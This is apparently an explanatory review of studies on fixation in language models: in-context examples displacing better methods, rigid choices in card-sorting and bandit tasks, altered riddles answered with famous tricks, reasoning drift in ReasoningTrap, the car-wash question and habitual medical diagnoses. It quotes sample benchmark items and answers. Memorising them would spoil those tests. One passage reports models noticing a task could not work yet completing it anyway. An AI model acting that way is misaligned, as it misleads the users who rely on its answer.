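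### Making 24 from 0, 2, 2 and 8

The arithmetic game in *MemTrapBench* is to make 24 from four numbers. An early puzzle might be 6, 8, 6, 8, with the solution (6 × 8) / (8 − 6) = 24. After a series of these, the final puzzle is 0, 2, 2, 8. Addition, subtraction, multiplication and division can't make 24 from those numbers, but a factorial can. The factorial of a whole number, written with an exclamation mark, is the product of all the whole numbers from 1 up to it, and by convention 0! = 1. This gives

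8 × ((2 + 2) − 0!) = 8 × (4 − 1) = 24.

*MemTrapBench* prints this as the answer without conversation history. With history, the answer is (8 × (2 + 2)) − 0 = 24, which is wrong because the left side equals 32.

People who play this game usually allow only the four basic operations and rarely think of 0!, so the missed answer is less ordinary than the earlier solutions and no simpler. The puzzle is closer to Luchins's extinction problem, because the practised operations fail. Earlier solutions block a method that the model can otherwise find, but the example isn't evidence about whether the model prefers long solutions to short ones.

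The earlier conversation also gives the model a reason to avoid factorials. In a full version of the item, the assistant solves twelve puzzles with basic arithmetic and says it can't make 24 in eight others. At least seven of those eight can be solved with factorials. For example, 8, 7, 8, 0 can be solved as 8 + 8 + 7 + 0! = 24. A reader would sensibly conclude that factorials were against the rules, and would then say that 0, 2, 2, 8 is impossible. *MemTrapBench* counts that reply as a failure, which seems harsh. The false equation is harder to excuse, because it is wrong whether or not factorials are allowed.

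### Correct examples that make a model worse

In *MemTrapBench*, the final question calls for something different from the earlier ones. Jang and colleagues removed this difference by using examples that follow the same formula as the question. They wrote 60 tasks in five sciences, in which the model has to recover hidden quantities from data and then use them. In one, the model receives temperature readings from a cooling object and has to work out the temperature of the surroundings and the rate of cooling before it can predict when the object will reach 30°C. The ten examples in the prompt give data and final answers but no working.

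The main tests ran GPT-5.2 on 50 versions of each task. GPT-4o sorted the written solutions by whether they derived the answer from a scientific formula, fitted a pattern to the examples, or mixed the two. It agreed with human readers on 96 of 100 sampled solutions.

| Subject | Correct, no examples | Correct, ten examples | Derived from a formula, no examples | Derived from a formula, ten examples |
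|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 88.3% | 72.7% | 100.0% | 80.3% |
| Chemistry | 66.0% | 59.8% | 91.8% | 81.3% |
| Physics | 85.0% | 85.2% | 99.8% | 93.8% |
| Biology | 71.2% | 72.5% | 87.8% | 74.7% |
| Geoscience | 55.3% | 68.7% | 85.7% | 65.7% |

In one economics task, GPT-5.2 had to calculate the consumer surplus in a market with two competing firms. Consumer surplus is the difference between what buyers are willing to pay and what they actually pay. Without examples, the model derived the correct figure of 1481.5. With ten solved examples, it correctly worked out that the firms would sell 66.7 units, but then estimated the surplus instead of deriving it. It found two examples with sales of 60 and 70 units and drew a straight line between their answers, which gave 1544.8.

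This result shows that earlier answers can displace a better method even when they are all correct and relevant. It is not quite a set effect, because the examples showed no method for the model to repeat. In economics, one example caused most of the drop, lowering accuracy from 88.3 to 76.4 percent. Accuracy was 72.7 percent with ten examples and 74.2 percent with twenty.

The change of method, to which Jang and colleagues attribute the loss in accuracy, explains only about half of it. Among the economics answers that still used a formula, accuracy fell from 88.3 to 78.2 percent. Had it stayed at 88.3, overall accuracy would have been about 81 percent instead of 72.7. The examples therefore seem to have interfered with the derivations too, unless the model kept using the formula mainly on the harder versions.

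In geoscience, the examples helped. One task gives the time sediment takes to settle through water and asks for the new time after a shift in depth. Without examples, GPT-5.2 used the right law but subtracted the shift from the depth instead of adding it. The examples made the right direction clear, and accuracy rose from 26 to 100 percent. Jang and colleagues say that such gains hide a loss of scientific reasoning, since some correct answers now came from fitting a pattern. However, accuracy also rose from 54.1 to 71.6 percent among the geoscience answers that still used a formula. A simpler explanation for much of the gain is that the examples supplied a convention the question had left unclear, which is a good use of examples.

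Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3 also did worse in economics and better in geoscience. Claude fell from 100 to 93.1 percent in economics and rose from 75 to 90.3 percent in geoscience. A few tasks strongly affect the averages, though. Without the two most extreme tasks in each subject, GPT-5.2's loss in economics shrinks from 15.7 points to 9.2, and its gain in geoscience from 13.3 points to 4.6.

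Warnings worked no better than "Don't be blind" did with Luchins's pupils, and perhaps worse. Economics accuracy was 67.9 percent when the prompt named the right equation and 69.2 percent when it told the model not to fit a pattern, both slightly below the result with examples alone. Having the model state the formula before it saw the examples raised accuracy to 75.4 percent, still well below 88.3 percent. Full worked solutions to the same task raised it to 99.7 percent, so a practised method helps a lot when it is the right one.

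Jang and colleagues also looked for the shift inside three small open models, where they could read the probabilities directly. For each question, they compared the probability of the answer from the scientific law with that of the answer from a straight-line fit to the ten examples. Adding the examples multiplied the fitted answer's probability by 4 to 17 on average, depending on the model, and cut the probability of the law's answer to 18–41 percent of its previous level (assuming the reported logarithms are natural). This measurement is useful because it doesn't depend on what a model writes about its own reasoning, but it doesn't identify the cause of the shift. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that this would require changing particular activity inside the network and observing whether the choice of method changes with it.

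### Always answering A

A cruder experiment shows copying most clearly. If psychologists hide a toy under box A several times and then, in full view, hide it under box B, babies of around 8 to 12 months often still reach for A. Han, Song and colleagues (2024) adapted this "A-not-B error" to language models in *In-Context Learning May Not Elicit Trustworthy Reasoning*. They gave each model 3 to 25 two-choice questions with answers, where A was always correct, and then asked a question whose answer was B. They compared the results with those from examples with an ordinary mix of A and B answers.

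The largest fall was in mathematics, where Llama3-8b went from 36 percent correct to 6 percent with 25 examples. The larger Llama3-70b fell only from 28 to 24 percent, and hardly any model did much worse on science questions. Asking Llama3-8b to explain its answers raised its score with 25 examples to 18 percent, but it scored 48 percent when it explained its answers without any examples.

Random guessing would get half of these questions right, so a model that scores 36 percent with ordinary examples has some other problem as well. Qwen1.5-7b improved on the mathematics questions when all the examples had the answer A and got worse with other letters, which Han and colleagues attribute to a bias about the letters themselves. The human comparison involved only four students. These models are also several generations old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. The experiment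 is still instructive because a run of As contains no method, so a model can carry over only the letter.

### Rules that change without warning

Feedback can also create a habit. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, the rule for matching cards (colour, shape or number) changes without warning after a run of correct matches. Matches that still follow the old rule are called perseverative errors.

In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave a reworded version to five models and 120 people. It had 64 rounds, and the rule changed after eight correct matches in a row. GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro made more correct matches than the people, and DeepSeek-R1 made about as many. The four better models made more perseverative errors than other errors, while people and DeepSeek-R1 made fewer.

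A perfect player would show the same pattern, so it need not mean that the better models are rigid. The rule changes without warning, so even the best strategy applies the old rule once more and makes an error. The player then has to guess between the two remaining rules, and will be wrong half the time. Over 64 rounds, that comes to about six perseverative errors and four others. People's additional errors were mostly of other kinds, such as lapses of attention, so perseverative errors made up a smaller share of their total. A better measure of perseveration would count only the uses of the old rule after the first error had revealed the change.

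de Langis, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, obtained much worse results from six open models, the largest of which had 72 billion weights. All six scored well below the 70 to 80 percent that is typical of people, according to earlier published studies. Some of the prompts even spelled out the strategy of keeping a rule after a correct match and changing it after an incorrect one. The models also failed to improve much as a rule stayed in force for longer. That suggests difficulty in finding and keeping any rule, which is a different problem from clinging to an old one. Two small reasoning models did no better.

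The models Li and colleagues tested were probably more capable, and they had an easier format. Li and colleagues listed all the earlier rounds in each prompt, along with the model's own reasons for its choices, and instructed the model to change the rule when it saw error messages. De Langis and colleagues presented the cards one at a time in a continuing dialogue. Either difference could explain the conflict. All the models in both studies are now old.

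### Repeated gambles

A model may also stick with a choice without evidence that it is better than the alternative. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) had DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5 choose 100 times between two planets that might hold gold. Each prompt listed the earlier choices and their results. In one version, which each model played 200 times, both planets yielded gold a quarter of the time.

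When the odds were equal, people in an earlier study divided their choices almost equally, but the models usually settled on one planet. At the least random setting, they chose the same planet at least 80 times in 90 to 97 percent of games and switched after only 3 to 9 percent of losses. When one planet gave a reward three-quarters of the time and the other a quarter, the models chose the better planet on 95 to 98 percent of rounds and rarely tried the other again.

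Neither habit reduced the models' payouts much. With equal odds, every strategy earns about 25 payouts in 100 rounds, and the models earned about that. With unequal odds that never change, staying with the better planet is correct, even after a loss. Wang and colleagues suggest testing games in which the odds shift, where sticking to an old choice would reduce payouts.

The repetition may not depend much on the rewards. Wang and colleagues fitted a learning model with the same parameter β as the formula for human choice given earlier. They capped β at 5, and the estimates with equal odds were almost exactly 5. At that value, a learner that valued its usual planet at 0.25 and an untried one at 0 would still switch on about one round in five, far more often than the models did. Something else must have made the models repeat their choices. Copying the previous choice is an obvious candidate,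 especially as the researchers allowed only a single token for each answer, which left no room for reasoning.

### When following precedent is the right thing to do

People who put worked examples in a prompt usually want the same method used again, so a model that repeats it may be doing what they want. To show fixation, an experiment needs a case in which following the examples conflicts with what the user wants.

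The simplest such case is one where the habit gives a wrong answer. The A-not-B prompts fit this description, since nobody who asks a mathematics question wants the answer A regardless of the numbers. The drone conversation also fits, because the user's latest request is for a simple number, although the user had insisted on XML so strongly that a cautious assistant might hesitate. The puzzle with 0, 2, 2 and 8 fits less well, because the conversation implies a rule against the right answer.

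Direct instructions are another control. In the economics tasks, Jang and colleagues told the model to apply the underlying law and not simply fit a pattern, but accuracy remained far below its level without examples. Compliance with what the user wanted can't explain that result.

The objection still mostly holds for critical problems, because the long method gives a correct answer there. The user loses only a little time and may well prefer consistency. The instruction to use the shortest solution, described earlier, would remove much of the ambiguity. The experimenter could also supply the five set problems without solutions and let the model solve them itself, as Luchins did with his pupils. The user would then not have endorsed any method, so if the model still wrote 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 more often than in the control run, obedience to the user's examples could not be the reason.

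## Familiar puzzles changed so that the answer is simple

A model can also acquire a habit in training, which starting a new conversation doesn't remove. To test for such a habit, researchers take a problem whose famous solution has probably appeared many times in the training data. They change a detail so that the answer becomes simple, then check whether the model still gives the famous solution. In one old riddle, two fathers and two sons catch three fish and take one each, which works because they are a grandfather, a father and a son. If they catch four fish instead, the simple answer is that they are four people, as two fathers and two sons ordinarily are. A model that still gives the three-generation answer is wrong, because three people taking one fish each would leave one over.

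Changing the numbers in a problem can lower a model's score even when the problem stays just as hard. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) told models how many brothers and sisters Alice has and asked how many sisters Alice's brother has. The answer is always one more than the number of Alice's sisters. GPT-4 was right nearly every time with some numbers and almost never with others. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 did better, but their accuracy also swung with the numbers.

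### Riddles with the trick taken out

Bella Fascendini and colleagues at Princeton University published the most direct test of this kind, *The Riddle Riddle*, in June 2026. They collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one of the original riddles, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday.

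Nine models answered each of the 60 items ten times, each time in a fresh conversation. The prompt asked for one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the answers, and a human coder who checked 240 of them mostly agreed with it. The researchers also gave 100 adults six items each on paper, three real and three altered.

| Solver | Real riddles correct | Altered riddles correct |
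|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 47.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 46.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0% | 39.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5% | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4% | 50.4% |
| All nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

The models did much worse once the riddles were made easy, while people did much better. Of the models' wrong answers to altered riddles, 90.8 percent used a trick interpretation. This also suggests habit, because merely losing track of a simple question would not usually lead to wordplay.

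Fascendini and colleagues had planned to accept a single answer to each item, but they found that some alternatives also worked and marked those correct too. For instance, they accepted the answer that the horse is called Sunday even when the cowboy leaves on Monday. Like the long method on one of Luchins's critical problems, that answer works, but a simpler one is available. Such answers were unusual. The models used a trick interpretation in 49.7 percent of their answers to altered riddles, but the error figures imply that the trick produced an acceptable answer in only about 5 percent. The study therefore provides a lot of evidence about mistaking an altered puzzle for a familiar one, but rather little about reaching a right answer by a needlessly elaborate route.

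To test whether the models had memorised the riddles, the researchers gave them the first 40 percent of each original's words and asked for the rest verbatim. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced 43 percent of the riddles almost word for word, and the models that reproduced more riddles also solved more of the originals. When a model's recall of a riddle was one standard deviation better, its odds of solving the original were 1.43 times as high, but its odds of solving the altered version were 0.76 times as high. A general weakness at word problems would not explain these opposite effects.

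However, a model can memorise a riddle and still solve an altered version. Gemini 3.1 Pro had memorised as many of the riddles as Claude Opus 4.6, but solved 86 percent of the altered ones, compared with Claude's 35 percent. The researchers estimated that Gemini tried a trick interpretation on about 3 percent of the altered riddles, compared with about 78 percent for Claude. The other eight models averaged only 46 percent on the altered riddles, so the overall average doesn't show that one model mostly avoided the problem.

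Fascendini and colleagues report that no model used extended reasoning, but they describe switching it off only for Qwen3.5, whose long answers kept exceeding a time limit, and leaving the other models at their default settings. If one of those models reasons by default, its score isn't comparable with the rest. The request for a one-sentence explanation also left the models little room to reconsider. The results therefore mostly reflect first answers, and a model might well catch the mistake if it had time to check.

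The comparison with people is only partly informative because the researchers excluded answers from people who already knew a riddle, so participants had no memorised solution to mislead them. They also saw original and altered riddles mixed together, which may have alerted them that some had no trick, while the models saw each riddle alone. A fairer comparison would test people who know the originals by heart. Some of them would probably also give the memorised answer to an altered riddle, such as three generations when there are four fish.

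### When more reasoning makes it worse

*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, May 2025) introduced ReasoningTrap, an earlier test of whether extra reasoning helps. (This is a different group from the Jang and colleagues who tested scientific formulas.) The test contains 84 altered problems from mathematics competitions and 80 altered logic puzzles. One puzzle, similar to those Luchins used, is to measure exactly 3 gallons with jugs that hold 3, 5, 4 and 2 gallons. The answer is to fill the 3-gallon jug.

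Other puzzles change the premise. In one, a car arrives at a partly full garage with infinitely many spaces, so the driver can take an empty one. This resembles a well-known paradox about a full hotel with infinitely many rooms, where every guest has to move along one room to make space for a new arrival. Another puzzle starts with a pair of permanently infertile rabbits, so the number of rabbits never changes. In the original, the rabbits breed every month and their numbers follow the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it.

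Jang and colleagues wanted to separate models that misread the new condition from models that registered it and then ignored it. GPT-4o-mini read the first 15 paragraphs of each answer and checked whether any part resembled a step in the correct solution. The researchers then calculated

accuracy given understanding = (correct answers that passed the check) / (all answers that passed the check).

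"Understanding" is too strong a name for this, because an answer passes if one step of the right solution appears early, regardless of how the model uses it. The check is still useful because it identifies answers where the model could have used the simple idea. The table gives ordinary accuracy on the logic puzzles and the share of answers that passed the check.

| Model | Correct, reasoning off | Correct, reasoning on | Passed check, reasoning off | Passed check, reasoning on |
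|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 64.5% | 38.0% | 86.2% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.7% | 37.2% | 84.2% | 96.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3% | 52.8% | 89.3% | 79.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9% | 65.6% | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| DeepSeek V3, then R1 | 54.0% | 50.6% | 80.0% | 97.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, then QwQ-32B | 30.2% | 38.4% | 73.0% | 97.7% |

The first four rows are the cleanest comparison because they test the same model with reasoning on and off, while the last two compare a model with a reasoning model trained from it. With reasoning on, Qwen3-235B almost always wrote down part of the right solution early, but gave the right answer only 38 percent of the time. Among the answers that passed the check, its accuracy fell from 74 percent with reasoning off to 38 percent with it on. Something in the later reasoning led it away from the partial solution it had already written. Gemini 2.5 Flash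 showed no drop in accuracy, so extra reasoning doesn't always have this effect.

The researchers tried to track the drift by comparing each paragraph of the reasoning with two written solutions, one to the original problem and one to the altered problem. They measured the share of paragraphs that more closely resembled the original solution. Accuracy hardly fell until this share reached about 40 percent, then dropped steeply. When reasoning models answered wrongly, the share also tended to rise as the reasoning went on. Similarly, chess players' eyes kept returning to the squares that mattered for the familiar mate.

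Jang and colleagues describe three ways the reasoning goes wrong. In "interpretation overload", the model keeps inventing new readings of a plain question and drifts between them. In "input distrust", it decides that the question contains a typo or a bad translation. In "partial instruction attention", it follows some of the instructions and overlooks the rest. In a changed version of Fibonacci's rabbit puzzle, one model dismissed the literal meaning of "permanently infertile" as too trivial and treated the rabbits as temporarily infertile, which led it back to the Fibonacci numbers. Another question included an explicit statement that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem, and the model took this for a mistake.

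If reasoning leads a model to wrong answers, cutting it short should help. The researchers tested this with Qwen3-32B on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. They stopped the model's reasoning after a fixed number of tokens and made it answer immediately.

| Limit on reasoning | Altered AIME problems | Original AIME problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 72.8% |
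| 10,000 tokens | 36.0% | 57.4% |
| 6,000 tokens | 39.7% | 50.0% |
| 2,000 tokens | 51.5% | 28.7% |

The tightest limit raised accuracy on the altered problems by 22 points but lowered it on the originals by 44. To use it without this loss, a developer would need to know beforehand which problems had been altered. Shorter reasoning doesn't always help on altered problems, either. On a second set of them, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 26.5 percent with low reasoning effort and 38.5 percent with high.

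The mathematics results are less trustworthy than the puzzle results, because some of the official answers are wrong. One altered problem asks for x when (x² + 2x + 1)/(x² − 1) equals 2 and x isn't 1. The official answer is 3 or −1, but −1 makes the denominator zero, so only 3 is right. Another assigns each whole number from 1 to 9 to one of the letters a to i, requires the values of a to f to be consecutive, and asks for the smallest positive value of (abc − def)/(ghi). The official answer is 1/36, but (1 × 5 × 6 − 2 × 3 × 4)/(7 × 8 × 9) is smaller, at 1/84. A third asks for the least value of a sum in which one term can be any number greater than 1, so no least value exists.

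Those are three of the six altered mathematics problems that Jang and colleagues print as samples. A careful solver is more likely than a hasty one to disagree with a wrong official answer, so these faults may exaggerate how much reasoning lowers accuracy. Many of the altered problems also aren't simple. In one, the solver must still work out the headings of two swimmers in a current.

The logic puzzles don't seem to share this weakness, although all 80 are variations on only ten ideas, so one misunderstanding can count several times. They are the better evidence that reasoning made some early 2025 models more likely to return to a famous solution. Later models may behave differently.

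### Could the model be correcting a typing error?

Someone who types four fish instead of three may have meant the famous riddle. If so, an assistant that answers the famous riddle is being helpful, even though it fails the test.

How sensible it is to suspect a slip depends on how people come to send such a prompt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 people send the fishing riddle. Of these, 9,900 mean the original, but 1 percent of them type 4 instead of 3, while the other 100 mean four fish. The four-fish version then arrives 199 times, 99 of them by mistake, so a model that suspects a slip is right about half the time. But hardly anyone adds a whole sentence like "this is not a Tower of Hanoi problem" by accident, so nearly everyone who sends it means it, however famous the original is.

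The objection is therefore reasonable for riddles that differ from the original by one number, and very weak for the rabbits and the Tower of Hanoi. Errors on the altered riddles are also more excusable because many of these riddles still end by asking how the situation is possible. People don't normally ask how three girls with three umbrellas stayed dry, so the question suggests a catch.

Fascendini and colleagues consider a similar objection, that expecting a trick is rational if riddle-shaped questions nearly always have one. They reply that it doesn't matter whether we call this rational, because either way the models don't evaluate whether the content calls for a trick. That seems hasty, because if users often do make mistakes, a model that weighed the content carefully might still conclude that the user had made one. A better reply is that a helpful model would mention its suspicion,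 or answer the question as written and add the famous version. Silently answering a different question fails users who meant what they typed. But the study made it hard for models to address both versions, because the prompt demanded one definitive answer. The researchers also excluded answers that hedged between two readings from the main results.

The most direct evidence comes from ReasoningTrap. Jang and colleagues told Qwen3-32B that the altered mathematics problems contained no typing errors and that it had to follow the instructions as given. They tried three wordings, one for each pattern of failure. Accuracy rose from 29.6 percent to between 36.0 and 42.7 percent on the altered AIME problems, and from 30.6 percent to between 32.0 and 40.5 percent on the second set of altered problems. Accuracy on the original problems changed by no more than three percentage points.

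Jang and colleagues conclude that the rigidity persists, and most answers were still wrong. But with reasoning off, the same model had scored only 43.4 percent on the altered AIME problems, so the best hint recovered almost all of the accuracy lost with reasoning on. On the other set, it recovered about 60 percent of the loss. These estimates are rough, with margins of six to eight points either way, and the faulty official answers affect them too. They still suggest that distrust of the question accounts for a good part of the problem in this model, and that one sentence from the user can remove much of it. The researchers didn't report the hints' effect on the logic puzzles, where reasoning lowered accuracy more and the official answers are more reliable.

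### Walking to the car wash

A question that spread across social media in February 2026 avoids the typing-error objection, because nothing in it looks like a mistake. The user wants to wash a car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. The question wasn't yet a famous puzzle, and it tests the broader habit of advising people to walk short distances, which is the right advice for most 50-metre trips.

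In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich reports asking 53 models the question ten times each. Only five chose "drive" every time, and 33 never did. Of 10,000 people who answered the same question online, 71.5 percent said drive, so people make this mistake too. GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten, while the newer GPT-5.2 was never right. The five models that were always right include Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, but also Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small and fairly old model that is unlikely to reason better than the dozens that failed.

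A model can give the right answer for a poor reason. Perplexity's Sonar Pro sometimes chose "drive" because walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them causes pollution. The same reasoning might have led it to recommend driving anywhere.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, dealt with this by writing each scenario twice. (They are not the Li and colleagues of the card-sorting test.) In one version a hidden requirement applies, and in the other a small edit removes it. For example, someone who wants to buy a gift card at the car wash can simply walk. Their main test, CORE-100, contains 100 such pairs that human raters had checked. The score is

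selectivity = P(cautious choice when the requirement applies) − P(cautious choice when it doesn't),

where the cautious choice is the one that allows for the requirement, such as driving. A model that always says "drive" scores zero. This is the same kind of subtraction as the one for measuring a set effect, and it supplies the control that the riddle study lacked.

| Solver | Cautious when the requirement applies | Cautious when it doesn't | Selectivity |
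|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 noticed every hidden requirement, but also acted on requirements that weren't there in nearly a fifth of its answers. It would have received full marks on a test with only trick questions. The human score is slightly inflated because the same ratings were used to choose the test scenarios.

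The models also did worse than their average on questions like the original. When an object had to be at the destination, the ten models made the cautious choice only 73 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4 did so 47 percent of the time. The models said "drive" in fewer than half of their answers to a question about crossing the street to have new tyres fitted to a car.

Li and colleagues also varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and calculated the exact odds of "walk" against "drive" in seven models, whose public weights made this possible. They compared the car wash with a trip to a coffee shop, where only the distance matters. The preference for walking faded with distance in much the same way for both trips, though it was lower for the car wash by a roughly constant amount on a logarithmic scale. A model that fully accounted for the need to bring the car would say "drive"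 to the car wash at every distance. Six of the seven models recommended walking at short range and switched to driving only between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

On a logarithmic scale, the formula for human choice given earlier is a similar sum of habit and benefit. If the habit of walking short distances is strong enough, a fixed push towards driving can't overcome it. The match is only in the arithmetic, since Li and colleagues didn't look inside the networks for the cause. But the match fits better with a model that gives the requirement some weight than with one that misses it altogether.

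Prompts that seem to help models answer the car wash question correctly may only make them say "drive" more often. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was never right in 20 attempts when given only the question, but was right 85 percent of the time when the prompt made it set out the situation and the task before choosing an action. A follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), got 100 correct answers out of 100 from Sonnet 4.6 with the same method, but accuracy fell to between 0 and 30 percent when the method was part of a longer prompt like those used in commercial products. Neither study included a version of the question in which walking was the right answer.

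Li and colleagues tried three similar prompts on four models and scored both versions. Only one of the twelve combinations clearly improved selectivity, and only by 0.04. In a fourth prompt, they asked the models to imagine that the most prominent thing in the question was unavailable. With this prompt, DeepSeek R1 became much more cautious where no requirement applied, and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53.

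Extra reasoning seems to help with these questions more often than it hurts, unlike in ReasoningTrap, but the evidence is thin. In *The Carwash Test, Part II*, the newsletter writer chorrocks tried the question in several chat products in May 2026, once in each setting. With reasoning off, GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 all recommended walking. With it on, all except 5.4 gave the right answer. In an April run, DeepSeek R1 had reached the right answer in its reasoning, then called the question a riddle and changed its answer to "walk". In May it still called the question a riddle but kept the right answer.

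*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tested 100 short trick questions and found that reasoning raised the scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 by about three points each. In some categories reasoning lowered scores, by as much as 26.7 points for GPT-5.4 on everyday physics. However, each category has only five questions. Tang mentions ten runs per question, but also 300 responses per model, which is three per question. If there were three runs, a fall of 26.7 points is four answers out of fifteen.

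Somewhat newer models still have this problem. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,145 questions that invite a calculation about a task that can't work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. Claude Opus 4.7 scored best of the twelve models, pointing out the problem and declining to go on in 54.8 percent of cases, compared with 45.5 percent for GPT-5.5. Wu and colleagues kept rewriting the questions until a strong model failed on them, and favoured the ones that caused the worst failures, so these figures don't show how often such mistakes occur in ordinary use.

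It is more telling that models sometimes noticed the problem and carried on. GLM-5.1 mentioned it but still completed the task in 44.0 percent of cases, and declined in 27.1 percent, so it carried on in about 62 percent of the cases where it had clearly noticed. (The 86.2 percent that Wu and colleagues report must leave out many of the cases where it declined.) The same calculation gives about 20 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. Qwen3-235B did much the same with the logic puzzles when it wrote down part of the right solution and then gave the wrong answer.

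Like most of the altered riddles, the car wash question tests whether a model mistakes an unusual case for an ordinary one. The wrong answer, "walk", isn't elaborate, since it is as short as "drive" and the reasoning behind it is simpler.

### Habitual diagnoses

Medical tests apply the same idea where a mistake would matter more. They measure misdiagnosis by habit, not needless complexity. *MedEinst*, from January 2026, contains 5,383 pairs of simulated patients with 49 diseases between them. The second patient in each pair has most of the first one's symptoms, but a few decisive details point to another disease. The main measure is the Bias Trap Rate:

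Bias Trap Rate = (pairs where the model gives the first patient's diagnosis to both) / (pairs where it diagnoses the first patient correctly).

Dividing by the correct diagnoses is sensible, because a model that can't recognise the first disease has no correct diagnosis to carry over.

| Model | First patient correct | Both patients correct | Bias Trap Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.3% | 15.8% | 51.9% |
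| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6% | 11.0% | 60.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1% | 12.4% | 43.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.3% | 11.9% | 43.5% |

When GPT-5 diagnosed the first patient correctly, it wrongly gave the second patient the same diagnosis about 52 percent of the time. It gave the correct diagnosis about 29 percent of the time and a different wrong one the remaining 19 percent. In over a third of its errors, GPT-5 never mentioned the decisive symptoms, and in others it mentioned them but explained them away.

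The researchers argue that better models develop stronger expectations and so are more likely to overlook contrary evidence. Their table supports this only loosely. GPT-5 had one of the higher trap rates, but it also diagnosed both patients correctly more often than any other model tested on its own. Baichuan-M2, a medical model with 32 billion weights, had the highest trap rate, 66.1 percent, even though it was less accurate than GPT-5 on the first patients.

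It is also unclear how much of the trap rate comes from habit. For the first patient in each pair, the researchers chose a case in which the probabilities of the two leading diagnoses differed by less than half a percentage point. They then changed only a few details to create the second patient. A model that repeats the first diagnosis may be giving too little weight to the new details rather than favoring common diseases. Making each disease the original diagnosis in half of the pairs would help distinguish these explanations. The cases seem sound, since four physicians reviewed 1,500 pairs and approved 96 percent of them.

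Unlike mARC, the set of clinical problems from 2025, *MedEinst* has no physicians' scores, so a trap rate of 50 percent could be worse than a doctor's or about the same.

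## Unusual uses of objects and misleading associations

Altered riddles test the associations a model has learned from famous questions. A model could learn similar associations for ordinary objects such as boxes, since most training text about boxes describes putting things in them. Duncker's candle problem, in which the solver has to use a tack box as a shelf, seems the obvious test for this.

### Why the candle problem fails as a prompt

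The solution is in the training text. Researchers often explain it when they introduce functional fixedness, as in *Trapped by Expectations* (2025), a study of people searching with chatbots. A model can therefore recall the right answer even if it would never have worked it out.

The candle problem is also easier in writing than with real objects. A prompt that lists "a candle, matches, a box and tacks" presents the box separately from the tacks, and Duncker's participants did better when the box was empty. Even the phrase "a box of tacks" mentions the box, whereas someone looking at the table may just see a supply of tacks.

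A fair test needs new problems, each in two versions that differ only in how they present the key object. Suppose a camper has to scrape a drainage channel around a tent. The camper has a torch, a towel and either "a biscuit tin full of playing cards" or "an empty biscuit tin and a pack of playing cards". The edge of the tin will do the job in both cases. The measure is again a subtraction:

fixation effect = P(solved when the tin is empty) − P(solved when the tin is in use)

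If a model solves 85 percent of problems that require an unusual use of an object when the object is empty, and 60 percent when it is in use (the numbers are invented), seeing the object in its usual role lowers the model's success rate by 25 percentage points. If it solves 60 percent in both cases, most of the failures probably have another cause. The model may not have learned that a tin's edge can cut through soil, which a direct question in a fresh conversation would reveal. It may also identify the use but then propose something that can't work.

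This comparison would miss one kind of fixation, because the word "tin" may suggest a container even when the tin is empty. An experimenter could test for that by describing a rigid metal box with thin edges in both versions and calling it a biscuit tin in only one.

### Everyday objects in unusual roles

The best-known test of unusual object use, *MacGyver* (Tian, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023), doesn't have such a control. *MacGyver* contains 1,683 everyday problems that GPT-4 wrote in three rounds. GPT-4 started with a simple problem, added a detail that ruled out an earlier solution, and then added objects that were probably useless. Human reviewers judged 1,306 solvable, and 1,073 of those required using an object in an unusual way, such as a wine bottle as a rolling pin.

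The researchers compared people and models on 323 of the problems. They collected about six answers to each problem from a pool of 252 people in Britain, and one from each of seven models. A randomly chosen human answer was right 65.1 percent of the time. Most of the models scored 35 to 42 percent, and GPT-4 and Claude 2 scored higher but still below people. The researchers also collected several answers per problem from GPT-4. By majority answer, people were right on 79.3 percent of the problems and GPT-4 on 73.3 percent.

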